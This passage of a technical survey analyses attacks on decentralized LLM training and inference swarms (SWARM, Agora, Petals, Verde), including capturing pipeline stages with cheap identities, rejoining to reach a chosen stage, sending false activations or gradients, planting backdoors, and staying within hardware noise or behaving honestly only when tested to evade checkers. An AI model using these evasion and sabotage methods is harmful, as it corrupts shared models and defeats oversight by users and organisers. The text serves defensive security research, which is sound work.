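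If newcomers can choose their stage, an attacker can capture one with few peers. With 16 stages and eight honest replicas at each, an attacker who adds nine identities to stage 6 has a majority there with under 7% of all peers. SENTINEL's verifier would then clear any flags on the attacker's peers, which could also outvote the honest replicas under a robust aggregation rule. Honest majorities at the other 15 stages would not help, since every microbatch has to pass through stage 6.

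Random assignment scatters these identities across stages. The chance that all eight land at the same stage is one in 268 million. For an even chance of holding half of some stage, the attacker would need about 63. At the earlier estimate of $1.21 an hour per peer, that raises the cost from $230 to about $1,830 a day. Random assignment also stops the attacker from choosing the stage. However, a determined saboteur could still afford this, and one who fakes the work could use cheaper machines.

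### The honest-majority lemma

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove how many malicious peers random assignment can absorb. Let $p$ be the number of stages, $d$ the number of replicas at each stage, $b$ the total number of malicious peers and $\varepsilon$ the accepted risk of failure. If

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}},$$

then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, fewer than half of the replicas at every stage are malicious.

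The proof treats each peer as malicious with probability $q = b/(dp)$, independently of the others. A stage then has $qd$ malicious peers on average, and it loses its honest majority if the actual number reaches $d/2$, which is $t = d(\tfrac12 - q)$ above the average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. For a sum of $d$ independent variables, each 0 or 1, the chance of exceeding the average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2t^2/d}$, which here gives

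$$\Pr[\text{a given stage fails}] \le e^{-2d\left(\frac12 - q\right)^2} .$$

The chance that at least one of $p$ stages fails is at most $p$ times this. Setting that product to at most $\varepsilon$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac12 - q \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(p/\varepsilon)}{2d}} .$$

Multiplying both sides by $dp$ and rearranging gives the lemma.

The table applies it to 16 stages with a 1% risk of failure. The last column is a direct binomial calculation for a swarm where a quarter of the peers are malicious.

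| Replicas per stage | Total peers | Malicious peers the lemma allows | Chance that some stage lacks an honest majority, with a quarter malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | No guarantee | 85% |
| 16 | 256 | 5 | 36% |
| 32 | 512 | 82 | 3% |
| 60 | 960 | 241 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 492 | About one in a million |

With eight replicas, the number used in most of SENTINEL's tests, the right-hand side of the lemma is −23, so the lemma gives no guarantee. The right-hand side first becomes positive at 15 replicas, where it is 0.98, still too low to allow even one malicious peer.

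The lemma gives no guarantee at eight replicas, but it is conservative, so this doesn't prove that a stage will be compromised. The risk is still high when calculated directly. If a quarter of the peers are malicious, a given stage of eight has four or more malicious peers about 11% of the time, and at least one of the 16 stages does 85% of the time.

A swarm of 128 peers can tolerate about eight malicious ones, or 6%, if the chance that any stage breaks must stay below 1%. Four malicious peers are enough to break a stage of eight. The chance that four particular peers share a stage is $\frac{7}{127}\times\frac{6}{126}\times\frac{5}{125}$, or about 1 in 9,500. Eight malicious peers contain 70 different groups of four, so the chance that any stage breaks is at most 0.74%. With nine, it rises above 1%.

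SENTINEL's main tests put exactly two or three malicious peers at each untrusted stage. Random assignment would rarely spread them so evenly. If 37.5% of all peers were malicious, it would leave at least one of the 16 stages without an honest majority more than 99% of the time. The tests therefore measure the detector's performance only when every untrusted stage has an honest majority.

Keeping one trusted machine at every stage helps only a little. Dolatabadi and colleagues give an example with 40 stages, each with one trusted machine and seven volunteers. If a quarter of the volunteers were malicious, at least one stage would still lack an honest majority about 95% of the time.

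Using fewer, larger stages helps much more. If a quarter of the same 128 peers were malicious, grouping them into four stages of 32 instead of 16 stages of eight would cut the chance of a failure from 85% to 0.8%. However, each peer would have to hold four times as many layers. Avraham and colleagues list other drawbacks of large stages: new peers take longer to download their stage, and averaging rounds take longer and fail more often.

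### What blockchain committees add

Some blockchains split their machines into committees, or shards, that each process part of the transactions. Their designers also have to place unvetted machines at random to keep every group mostly honest, and they have worked on this problem for longer than the designers of training swarms.

Committees in sharded blockchains are much larger than SENTINEL's stages. According to *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018), if a quarter of the machines are malicious, a committee needs 80 members to keep the chance of losing its honest majority below about one in a million. Protocols that tolerate only a third of members being faulty need committees of more than 600. SENTINEL needs only a simple majority, so it would take 80 peers per stage, or 1,280 peers for 16 stages.

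Part of the gap comes from the lower risk that blockchain designers accept. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) contains a bound that is tighter than Hoeffding's. For a committee of $c$ members drawn from a population with a malicious share $f$, it simplifies to

$$\Pr[\text{at least half are malicious}] \le \bigl(4f(1-f)\bigr)^{c/2} .$$

With 16 stages, a quarter of peers malicious and a 1% risk, this requires 52 replicas per stage, compared with 60 under the lemma. An exact binomial calculation requires only 37, so organisers should use it instead of either bound. For a malicious share below a third, the paper gives the shortcut $e^{-c/12}$, where $c$ is the committee size, but this appears to be wrong. For a committee of 240, it gives about $2\times10^{-9}$, well below the paper's directly calculated $2.8\times10^{-8}$. The correct expression is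 about $e^{-c/17}$.

The lemma's assumption that peers are malicious independently of each other is also only approximate. If exactly 32 of 128 peers are malicious, each malicious peer at a stage makes the stage's other peers less likely to be malicious, and the chance that a given stage of eight fails is 10.7% instead of 11.4%. According to *Carnot* (2023), which describes a blockchain protocol, the independent version is exact when the total number of malicious machines is random. The lemma still holds because Hoeffding's inequality applies in both cases.

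Open membership is a bigger problem because *Carnot* and the lemma both assume a fixed set of machines, while volunteers come and go. *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* (2020) describes how RapidChain, a sharded blockchain, handles this. Its committees agree on a new size at regular intervals, for example once a week, and admit more members if the risk has risen. A swarm could adjust its minimum number of replicas per stage in the same way.

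### Leaving and rejoining

Even if every assignment is random, the mix of peers at a stage can shift over time, because attackers have a reason to stay. Suppose a stage starts with six honest peers and two malicious ones, and malicious peers never leave. A newcomer replaces each honest peer that leaves, and a quarter of newcomers are malicious. After eight honest departures, the attackers will on average have gained two more places and hold half the stage.

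Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures in Agora's 40-day run. If those were spread evenly over the five stages open to contributors, each would have had about three a day and reached eight in less than three days.

An attacker can also reach a chosen stage by quitting after each wrong assignment and rejoining under a new identity. With 16 stages, this takes 16 attempts on average, so placing eight identities at the chosen stage takes about 128. In a system with five open stages, it takes about 40. A newcomer must learn its stage before it can download the weights, so it can abandon an unwanted assignment with little wasted work. Agora's admission service limits how fast newcomers can join, which slows the attack but does not prevent it.

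*Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* uses a fresh random number to shuffle all the machines and assigns them by the shuffled order. A swarm could similarly collect registrations for a few hours, then draw a random number and assign the whole group at once, so each retry would mean waiting for the next draw. Registration would have to close before the draw, because an attacker who knew the number in advance could generate identities until one matched the wanted stage.

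### Placement rules that an attacker can steer

SWARM and Agora both send new peers to stages that are short of machines, rather than assigning them purely at random. This keeps the pipeline fast but makes the assignment predictable.

An attacker who wants stage 6 can wait until an honest peer leaves it and join immediately, when stage 6 is likely to be the stage most short of peers. Knocking honest peers offline, for example by flooding their connections, would open places sooner. In SWARM, a malicious peer already at stage 6 can also falsely report a long queue, which sends the next newcomers there. Some of them would be honest, so the attacker would have to time the false report for when its own peers join.

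Organisers could avoid this by assigning volunteers to stages at random and filling the gaps with their own machines. But a run made up mostly of volunteers may not have enough trusted machines to keep every stage supplied. Without balancing, throughput would fall, as it did in Ryabinin and colleagues' simulation.

### Reshuffling during a run

Organisers could also move peers to new stages at intervals. Sharded blockchains do this routinely. According to *Sharding-Based Proof-of-Stake Blockchain Protocols* (2021), a coordinating chain shuffles the committees every epoch, a fixed period of time. Reshuffling breaks up attackers who have slowly gathered at one stage. It would also disrupt a peer planting a backdoor gradually, as in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, because the peer would have to start again with different layers, though any changes it had already got into the average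 would remain.

Moving a peer to another stage is slow in training. At Snewin's 2.4 GB per layer, downloading a four-layer stage takes about 13 minutes at 100 Mbps. In Node-0, a peer that could not finish the download within five averaging rounds had to start over.

When a peer changes stages in Agora, most of the delay comes from the 500 catch-up steps after the download. If passages are about 4,000 tokens long, as Avraham and colleagues' bandwidth estimate implies, a step would take about 48 seconds at the run's 170,000 tokens per second, and the catch-up would take nearly seven hours. A peer that moved every day would spend more than a quarter of its time catching up, and one that moved every week would spend about 4%. The peers also can't all move at once, because each stage needs some peers that already hold its current weights.

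Each reshuffle also adds another chance of leaving some stage without an honest majority. If that chance is 1% per draw, it will happen at least once in 40 daily draws with a probability of 33%. With a quarter of the peers malicious, keeping the total risk over all 40 draws at 1% would take 89 replicas per stage under the lemma, compared with 60 for a single draw. With only eight replicas per stage, each draw would leave about two of the 16 stages without an honest majority, so reshuffling would mostly just change which stages are affected.

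### Making identities expensive

These calculations treat the malicious share of peers as given, but an attacker who can create identities without spending resources can make that share as large as necessary. Random assignment therefore protects a run only if creating each identity requires money or other resources.

Agora's entry requirements are a modest obstacle to an attacker running several identities. Contributors must have a minimum bandwidth and low enough latency, and Avraham and colleagues estimate that each needs about 113 Mbps in the worst case when averaging uses 16-bit numbers. Eight identities would need about 900 Mbps, which one well-connected server could provide. The catch-up period mostly takes time, because a fake identity needs hardly any computing power for the first 400 steps. Organisers could also ask for a deposit, so that each extra identity costs money up front.

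Trainer nodes can make it harder for an attacker to run many identities by regularly recomputing a sample of each peer's results. An identity that does no real work will soon fail these checks, so the attacker would need computing power for every identity, and ten identities sharing one graphics card would be slow. The system could also weight votes by verified work instead of counting peers, so that splitting one machine into ten identities would gain nothing. But a few fast cards could then outvote a larger number of volunteers with older hardware.

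## Petals: dishonest servers in shared inference and fine-tuning

In a training swarm, every stage's weights keep changing, so anyone rechecking a peer's work must first get the right weights. Petals avoids this problem because its volunteers jointly run a finished model whose weights stay fixed. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) presented the system as a way to use models too large for one person's hardware. Some of the same researchers also designed SWARM, which has a lot in common with Petals.

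### Servers, clients and chains

A volunteer's machine, called a server, loads as many consecutive layers as its graphics card can hold. The server does the job of a stage peer but never updates its weights. The user's machine, called the client, keeps the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token.

To generate text, the client picks a chain of servers that together hold all the layers. It sends the prompt through the chain, chooses the next token from the result, then sends that token through the chain. Each server stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so only one token's activations need to be sent at each step. The client also keeps a copy of everything it sent to each server. If a server goes offline, the client sends those copies to a replacement, which uses them to rebuild the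 lost results.

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, describe how the client chooses its chain of servers by adding up each server's computing time and network delay and taking the fastest path. The client measures the delay itself but relies on each server to report its own computing speed. A malicious server could therefore attract clients by overstating its speed. The false claim would also keep honest new servers away from its layers, because each new server joins the layers with the lowest total announced speed.

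Clients can also fine-tune the model. Training all of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory. A Petals client instead trains a small addition, such as a soft prompt (learned vectors placed before the text) or an adapter (a small module inserted between the model's layers). The servers run the backward pass through their frozen layers and return activation gradients, which the client uses to update its addition.

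In a test with 14 servers in Europe and North America, BLOOM generated 0.83 tokens per second. A single machine that keeps the model in ordinary memory and swaps layers onto its graphics card could reach at most 0.18. In a controlled test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, three T4 cards generated 2.29 tokens per second, compared with 0.139 when swapping layers.

Joining the public Petals network as a server took two terminal commands, according to Yandex Research's *Petals*. Willison reported in a January 2023 blog post, also titled *Petals*, that the network worked as advertised. A later Petals README lists models up to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It is unclear how active the public network still is in 2026.

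### What false activations do to generated text

A false activation can corrupt every stage's weights in pretraining, but in Petals it can't change any server's weights, so the immediate damage is limited to the client whose text is being processed. The client also runs both ends of the model, so a server can't directly change the prompt or the choice of token. However, one client can serve many people. The project's chat website ran a single client program for all its visitors.

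A false activation can affect the rest of a response. If it leads the client to choose a wrong token, that token becomes part of the text the model continues from. Honest servers further down the chain also store intermediate results computed from the false activation. Replacing the malicious server doesn't clear these results, because the client resends past inputs only to the replacement. To be safe, the client would have to restart the response on a new chain.

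As in SWARM, a client bans a server that fails, but not one that returns false results on time. Borzunov and colleagues tested recovery by shutting down random servers and checking that outputs and gradients were still correct, which covers crashes but not dishonest servers.

A longer chain of servers is more likely to include a malicious one. With 8-bit weights, BLOOM fits on 22 servers with 8 GB GPUs. If 5% of servers were malicious and clients chose servers at random, 68% of 22-server chains would include at least one malicious server, compared with 14% of chains of three large servers.

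Servers also see users' activations, and servers holding the first layers can use these activations to recover the text. Borzunov and colleagues therefore advise anyone with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or a private network.

### What happens to a client's adapter

Suppose the three stages from the earlier example, with weights 2, 3 and 0.5, are now frozen Petals servers. The client trains only a soft prompt, represented by a single number $p$ that the first server receives as input. The model outputs $3p$ and the target is 4, so the best value is $p = 1.33$.

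At $p = 1$ the output is 3, the error is −1, and the gradient for $p$ is −1 × 0.5 × 3 × 2 = −3. With honest servers, a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.01 raises $p$ to 1.03. If the second server reverses the sign of the activation gradient it sends back, $p$ falls to 0.97 and the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

In the pretraining version of this attack, the loss still fell because the stages after the attacker kept learning and compensated for the damage. Frozen servers can't compensate, so the client can see that something is wrong. If the client also trains its own output layer, that layer might hide some of the damage.

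The attacker's position matters less in prompt tuning than in pretraining. A false activation gradient affects only the parameters that come before the attacker in the chain. A soft prompt comes before every server, so any server can corrupt it.

A server that uses altered weights consistently is harder to notice. If the second server uses −3 instead of 3, the output is $-3p$, and training moves $p$ towards −1.33, where the loss is zero, so the run looks successful to the client. If the client later uses the same prompt on an honest chain, the output is −4 and the loss is 32, up from 0.5 before training. The client can catch this by testing the prompt on a different chain before relying on it.

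During fine-tuning, clients can split each batch among several servers, which dilutes any one attacker's influence. This also makes robust aggregation useful again, because the client gets many gradients for the same prompt from different chains. Nobody appears to have tried robust aggregation on Petals. It works only if most chains have no dishonest servers, which would be likely with three servers per chain in the example above, but not with 22.

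A corrupted adapter can spread beyond the client that trained it, because Petals lets clients publish their trained modules on the Hugging Face Hub, a model-sharing site, where others can download them.

Ersoy and colleagues list fine-tuning systems like Petals among those threatened by their backdoor attack. But their attacker held a stage that was being trained, so its altered weights became part of the finished model. A Petals server adds no weights to the result, which consists of the client's own adapter and the public model. A server with backdoored weights therefore affects only the clients that use it, and only while they use it. Ersoy and colleagues did not test whether a server could plant a backdoor in the client's adapter by sending false activations and gradients. The original threat would apply if volunteers began to update the main model together, which Borzunov and colleagues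 suggested in 2022 as a future step.

### Pledges, hashes and validators

Both Petals papers acknowledge that servers may return wrong results, either to influence other people's output or to collect rewards without doing the work. Contributors earned no rewards at the time, but the designers were considering points that could be exchanged for faster service.

In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues proposed a safeguard based on these points. A server could deposit some as a pledge that its outputs were correct, perhaps in exchange for a higher price. For each request, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the input and output. Anyone who had the input could redo the computation and check the result against the hash. If a trusted third party confirmed a mismatch, whoever found it would collect the pledge. The finder could be a suspicious client or a "bounty hunter" who sends requests to many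 servers to catch errors. The pledge would have to be worth more than a server gains by cheating.

The hash is the weak point because it changes completely if even one digit changes, and honest machines round differently. In a 2025 experiment by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, cited in *DiFR* (2025), 1,000 runs of the same input through the same software gave 80 different responses, even though the model always picked its most likely token. Petals servers run on anything from gaming cards to workstation cards, so their activations would probably differ at least as often. If a mismatched hash counted as proof of cheating, honest servers would lose their pledges.

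The hash would still be useful as a record of what the server sent, because it would prevent the server from denying its output and the client from inventing a false one. In a dispute, the client would give the input and output to the third party, which would check them against the published hash and then redo the computation, allowing for a small difference in the result.

In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues suggested a different scheme, in which a few validator peers would regularly send test requests to all servers, ban those that answered incorrectly, and possibly take back their rewards. They note that the tests must be hard to tell apart from ordinary requests, since otherwise a malicious server could behave honestly only when tested. Disguising the tests is difficult in practice because servers holding the first layers can recover the text and could notice repetitive test prompts, and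 a validator that visits every server in turn leaves a recognisable pattern. *VeriLLM* (2025), which describes a newer system for shared inference, considers attackers who use message timing to guess whether they are being checked.

Their other suggestion was for clients to run the same data through several chains with no servers in common and compare the results. This would catch a server that the validators had missed. But if 5% of servers were malicious, two chains of 22 would both be free of malicious servers only about a tenth of the time, and a mismatch wouldn't show which chain was wrong. Comparing one stage at a time would take less compute. The client already stores each server's input, so it could send that input to a second server holding the same layers, and use a third to settle disagreements by majority vote.

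The extra load might be modest during text generation. In a test with 12 servers and slow connections, generating text for eight clients at once slowed each one by only about 20%, probably because servers spend much of their time waiting for the network.

Neither paper reports building any of these safeguards. An early Petals README says the team was still working on the points, which might be exchanged for "increased security guarantees". There seems to be no published evidence that pledges or validators were ever used.

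### Why rechecking is easier than in pretraining

The weights of a Petals model are public and never change. One BLOOM layer takes about 2.5 GB in 8-bit form, so a checker with an 8 GB GPU could download a few layers and check every server that holds them, one after another.

The tolerance can also be tighter than in Agora, where honest replicas hold slightly different weights, because Petals servers all start from the same published weights. They can store those weights in either 8 or 4 bits per number, so the checker must know which format the server promised. A server that promised 8 bits and secretly used 4 could hold about twice as many layers on the same card, and so claim more credit.

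Late detection also does less harm, because false results never enter the shared weights. The organisers can ban the server and warn the affected clients, and no other client's work needs repairing.

Checking a finished response is also faster than generating it, because a checker can process the whole text in one pass through the chain, while generation needs a pass for every token. In the 14-server test, BLOOM processed existing text at 32.6 tokens per second, 39 times the speed of generation. According to *VeriLLM*, checking takes only about 1% as much computation as the original inference, and the system needs just one honest verifier.

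### Checkers tested on split models

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, tested four checking methods on three open models split as in Petals. The models came from the Qwen, Muse and Gemma families and had roughly 30 billion parameters each. Five workers held the layers, and the client kept both ends of the model. The tasks were maths problems, coding and following instructions.

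Three of the methods compare a worker's activations with trusted reference values:

- TopLoc reduces the activations to a compact fingerprint that tolerates small rounding differences.
- Activation-DiFR compresses them into short vectors, using random projections, and applies a trained detector to the differences.
- TAO sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network and narrows a dispute down to the operation that went wrong.

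The fourth is SENTINEL, which uses running averages instead of recomputation. *DiFR* also has a method that checks only the finished text, using a shared random seed. This method would help little in Petals, where the client picks the tokens itself and the servers send only activations.

TopLoc, Activation-DiFR and TAO accepted every honest run. This test was easier than the one a volunteer checker with a different graphics card would face, because the reference values came from honest runs in the same experiment.

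SENTINEL accepted 98% of honest runs on the Muse model, but only 29% on Gemma and 12% on Qwen. Shi and colleagues had adapted it to responses of varying length and frozen its averages, so these figures don't apply to the original training version. The poor result is unsurprising, because in training SENTINEL compares many peers on similar web text at every step, whereas inference requests can be about anything. Recomputation is much easier when the weights are fixed, so there is little reason to rely on averages here.

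The study also measured how much activations differ between honest machines. On Nvidia A100 and H100 data-centre cards, the activations after the first fifth of the model usually differed by less than 0.5% of their overall size for Qwen and Gemma, and by less than 0.9% for Muse. In Gemma, 1% of the positions in the activation vector accounted for 87% of the squared difference, compared with 15% in Muse. A checker that uses how the differences are distributed can be stricter than one that measures only their total. TAO, for example, rejected about half the runs in which Gemma's activations contained random noise no larger than the differences between honest machines.

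Checks that tolerate small numerical differences remain vulnerable. Shi and colleagues found that a single malicious worker could ruin the models' answers while keeping its errors within the range of ordinary hardware differences, and that the checkers rarely identified it. To avoid blaming honest workers, they suggest recomputing each output from the input the worker actually received. Many systems would need extra storage for these inputs, but a Petals client already keeps them to recover from failures.

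This would not catch a worker whose changes are within the tolerance at its own stage. It might work better against cruder attacks such as ActivationBackdoor, a 2026 attack by Su, Zhang and colleagues that makes a hosted model misbehave only under chosen conditions. According to Shi and colleagues, ActivationBackdoor doesn't try to keep its changes small, and Su and Zhang's team tested it against a detector of unusual activations, not recomputation.

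## Verde: referees, stakes and reputation

The attackers in Shi and colleagues' tests hid their changes within the range of ordinary hardware differences. If all honest machines produced identical numbers, any difference between two results would prove that someone had computed wrongly. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Gensyn, describe a system that works this way in *Verde*. They designed it for customers who pay strangers to train or run a model. Two or more parties do the same job, and if their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong by redoing one small piece of it.

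### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

The underlying idea, refereed delegation, comes from a 2013 paper by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary computer programs. If two machines start from the same state and end with different results, they must have diverged at some first step, and the referee only has to find that step and redo it.

In Verde, each provider trains the whole model on the same data. (Arun and colleagues call the providers "trainers", but they are unrelated to a swarm's trainer nodes.) Each provider periodically saves a checkpoint of the weights and optimizer data. At the end, it sends the referee a hash of its final checkpoint, and if all the hashes match, there is no dispute.

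Suppose two providers' hashes differ after a job of 8,000 steps, and each provider saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The providers send the hashes of all 20, which agree up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and hash their state every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the hashes first differ, hashing every step. Each provider therefore reruns 420 steps, about 5% of the job, to find the disputed step. With 100 checkpoints per round, each would rerun only about 1% of the job but need more storage. For the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes. The optimizer data is twice as large as the weights, so storing both would triple these figures.

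The referee then runs a second search within the disputed step. Each provider lists every operation in the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update, in an agreed order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ.

The three-stage network from earlier shows why the first difference is enough. Suppose two providers each train the whole network, and one flips the result of the second multiplication.

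| Operation | Honest provider | Dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|
| Input × first weight (1 × 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Result × second weight (2 × 3) | 6 | −6 |
| Result × third weight (0.5) | 3 | −3 |
| Result − target (4) | −1 | −7 |

The lists first differ at the second multiplication, where both providers had the inputs 2 and 3. The referee multiplies them, gets 6 and rules against the second provider. It ignores the later differences, so errors that cascade from the first one cannot lead it to blame an honest party.

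The dishonest provider could claim instead that the second weight was −3. To prevent this, Verde hashes the checkpoint's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole checkpoint. This Merkle tree lets a provider prove with a short string of hashes that a value was in the checkpoint. Both providers agreed on the starting checkpoint, so only the honest one can prove its weight. If the dishonest provider claims that the incoming number was −2, the referee looks at the previous operation, whose output both providers listed as 2. If it lists a different operation, the referee compares that operation with the model's published structure. The referee has to recompute the operation only when both providers list the same operation and inputs. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

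The honest provider wins the dispute even if all the others are lying. But if every chosen provider returns the same false result, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. If a quarter of providers collude, there is a 1.6% chance that three chosen at random are all dishonest. Choosing four brings the risk below 1%, while majority voting needs 19 for the same level of risk. Arun and colleagues also warn about shared faults, for example when two providers rent machines in the same data centre.

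### Making different machines round alike

This only works if honest providers get identical results, down to the last digit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of common neural-network operations that always adds numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The entries don't affect each other, so RepOps lets a GPU compute them in parallel in any order, but it fixes the order of the additions within each sum.

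This leaves some of the GPU's parallel hardware idle. For large matrices, the multiplication took about 35% longer than the standard version on a T4 and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives a figure of under 30%, which these benchmarks don't support. The table shows the extra time for complete models.

| Task | T4, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, training | 258% | 312% | Not reported |
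| Llama, 1 billion parameters, inference | 218% | 58% | Not reported |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, training | 374% | 67% | Not reported |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, inference | Not reported | Not reported | 98% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning an adapter | Not reported | Not reported | 126% |

With two providers, training the one-billion-parameter model takes 3.3 times the computation of an ordinary run on A100s and 9.5 times on T4s. That is far less than a cryptographic proof of correct computation needs, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the computation of the program itself or more. But the cards that volunteers are likely to own slow down most, and a T4 would train at about a fifth of its normal speed.

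These overheads are relative to ordinary training with 32-bit numbers, the only format that RepOps supported at the time. Many projects train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, so their overhead would be larger. Arun and colleagues mention an alternative by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, who compute with 64 bits, round to 32 and record the doubtful rounding decisions. This method slows GPT-2 training by only 20% to 40%, but it produces 18 MB of rounding records per step and fails if hardware differences reach the digits that remain after rounding.

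### Moving the dispute to a single stage

Dolatabadi and colleagues cite Verde when they call checkpoint-based verification ineffective against attacks between stages. They don't explain why there, but they object to random sampling because it can catch an attack too late, and the same objection probably applies to checkpoints. By the time two checkpoints differ, the false values have already affected the weights.

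Checkpoints also don't record what each peer received, so they can't show that an honest peer computed correctly from a bad input. If a stage 2 peer sends −6 instead of 6, the honest stage 3 peer updates its weight in the wrong direction, and its checkpoint looks false to anyone who reruns the step with the true activation.

Verde also needs a job that a second party can repeat exactly, with the starting weights, data and batch size fixed in advance. A swarm's routes change, so its jobs can't be repeated this way, and most volunteers couldn't hold the whole model anyway.

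Limiting each dispute to one microbatch at one stage would avoid most of these problems. Each peer would sign a hash of the input it received, the output it returned and the weights it used. If another replica computed a different output from the same input, both would list their operations, and a referee would redo the first one that differed. The trainer node could act as referee if the organisers run it. It sent the input, so nobody can dispute what the input was, and redoing a single operation takes little memory.

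The correct weights are harder to establish. The referee needs either the stage's correct weights or a trusted hash of them, against which the two peers can prove the values they used. In Verde, the referee knows the starting weights, and each later checkpoint is either agreed on or settled by a dispute. A swarm stage's weights also depend on gradients from all its replicas. SWARM's organisers could take the hash reported by most replicas, which would again require an honest majority, or get it from a trusted replica at every stage. In Agora, the replicas' weights drift apart between averages, so each peer would have its own hash, and the referee would have to verify that peer's updates since the last averaging round.

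RepOps works only on a single GPU, and Arun and colleagues leave pipeline parallelism to future work. A typical volunteer runs one stage on one GPU, so this is less of an obstacle than it seems. RepOps doesn't cover the averaging between replicas, which must also add its numbers in a fixed order to be reproducible.

The system would also have to keep the inputs until the dispute period ended. Even in Agora's compressed form, one passage takes up 0.8 MB at each stage boundary. An optimizer step of 2,048 passages takes up 1.7 GB, so an hour of training produces about 125 GB per boundary for the activations alone. Organisers could store a few hours of this but probably not a whole run.

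If the trainer node passes on a result without waiting for the second replica, the referee rules too late to keep a false value out of training. The referee can then only impose a penalty, and whether this prevents cheating depends on how large the penalty is.

### When a deposit deters cheating

Suppose that faking a microbatch saves a peer an amount $c$ and that checkers catch each false result with probability $q$. A peer that they catch loses a deposit, or stake, of size $S$, which in blockchain systems is known as slashing. On average, one false result earns the peer $c - qS$. Cheating loses money if

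$$S > \frac{c}{q} .$$

If cheating saves a peer one cent per result and the checkers catch 1% of false results, the deposit must exceed one dollar to make cheating unprofitable. The threshold is the same for a peer that cheats until the checkers ban it, because it sends 100 false results on average and so saves one dollar.

This assumes that the penalty comes immediately. If the peer can send $n$ false results before the first ruling, it saves $nc$ and the checkers catch it with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, so the deposit must satisfy

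$$S > \frac{nc}{1-(1-q)^n} .$$

For 1,000 results, the deposit must be about $10 instead of $1. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the price of renting a stage peer at $1.21 an hour, so faking a full day's work saves up to $29. If rulings take a day, the deposit should be above $29 and must stay locked for that day.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* proposes a similar arrangement to avoid paying for every training job twice. One provider does the whole job, a blockchain randomly picks one interval between checkpoints, and a second provider reruns only that interval. Gensyn argues that a rational provider will be honest if the penalty far exceeds the reward. Suppose the job has 20 intervals and costs the provider $C$. Faking $k$ intervals saves $kC/20$, and the check catches it with probability $k/20$, so any penalty above $C$ is enough, however many intervals the provider fakes.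 Withholding payment for the job would therefore be enough if that payment exceeds $C$.

A saboteur is much harder to deter. If an attacker gains $G$ from outside the system, for example from a rival company, the deposit must exceed $G/q$, where $q$ is the chance that the checkers catch the attack. For a gain of $10,000 and a 1% chance of being caught, the deposit must exceed $1 million. If the attack takes 60 false microbatches and the organisers recheck 5% of the work, the chance rises to 95% and the required deposit falls to about $10,500, which is still a year's rent for the stage peer's machine. Few volunteers would put down that much. Organisers also don't know $G$, so they can't tell whether a deposit is large enough.

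The checkers need an incentive too. If cheating is rare, a checker paid only for finding false results earns almost nothing and may stop checking, so organisers could plant some false results for it to find. They should not give the finder a cheating server's whole deposit, as the pledge scheme for Petals does, because a server that expected to be caught could report itself through a second identity and get its money back. Only the part of the deposit withheld from the finder would deter such a server.

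### When honest peers lose their deposits

Wrongly banning a volunteer deprives the project of a machine, and taking the deposit also costs the volunteer money. SENTINEL's published scores suggest how often this might happen. In each of the three mixed-attack tests, 65 of the 104 peers in untrusted stages were honest. The precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly accused about three, seven and eight of them, or 5% to 12%. At those rates, an honest peer would lose $1 to $4 on average with a $29 deposit, and $480 to $1,290 with a $10,500 deposit. The tests ran for only 5,000 steps, and it is unclear whether false accusations would continue at the same rate in a longer run.

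An honest peer has a reason to join only if its expected profit $w$ exceeds its expected loss $aS$, where $a$ is the chance of wrongly losing the deposit. The deposit therefore has to satisfy

$$\frac{c}{q} < S < \frac{w}{a} .$$

With a profit of $20 and a 10% chance of a false accusation, the deposit can't be more than $200. If the project doesn't pay its volunteers, $w$ is zero and any risk of losing the deposit leaves them worse off.

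The false-positive rate for single outputs can also be misleading. Dolatabadi and colleagues give less than 1% as an example target, though they used 0.01% for activations in their main experiments. If flags fell at random at a rate of 1%, the detector would ban an honest peer after about 900 steps on average, even though it forgives violations after clean steps.

A detector's flag should therefore only start a dispute, and no one should lose a deposit unless the referee rules against them. With bit-identical operators, an honest peer would win every dispute unless its hardware failed or it held the wrong weights. A newcomer that received false weights from a malicious peer would lose its deposit, so newcomers should compare the hash of their download with a trusted one before they sign anything. Accusers should also put down a deposit, to deter attackers from wasting honest peers' time with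 baseless disputes.

### Reputation that peers can spend or abandon

A good record can partly replace a deposit. If a peer expects to earn $V$ from future work and a ban would end this, it loses $S + V$ when the checkers catch it, so the condition becomes $S + V > c/q$.

But $V$ shrinks as the run nears its end. An attacker can work honestly for weeks and cheat in the last few days, when there is little future pay left to lose. A backdoor planted then is also more likely to survive, because less honest training follows. A deposit that organisers return some time after the run doesn't have this weakness.

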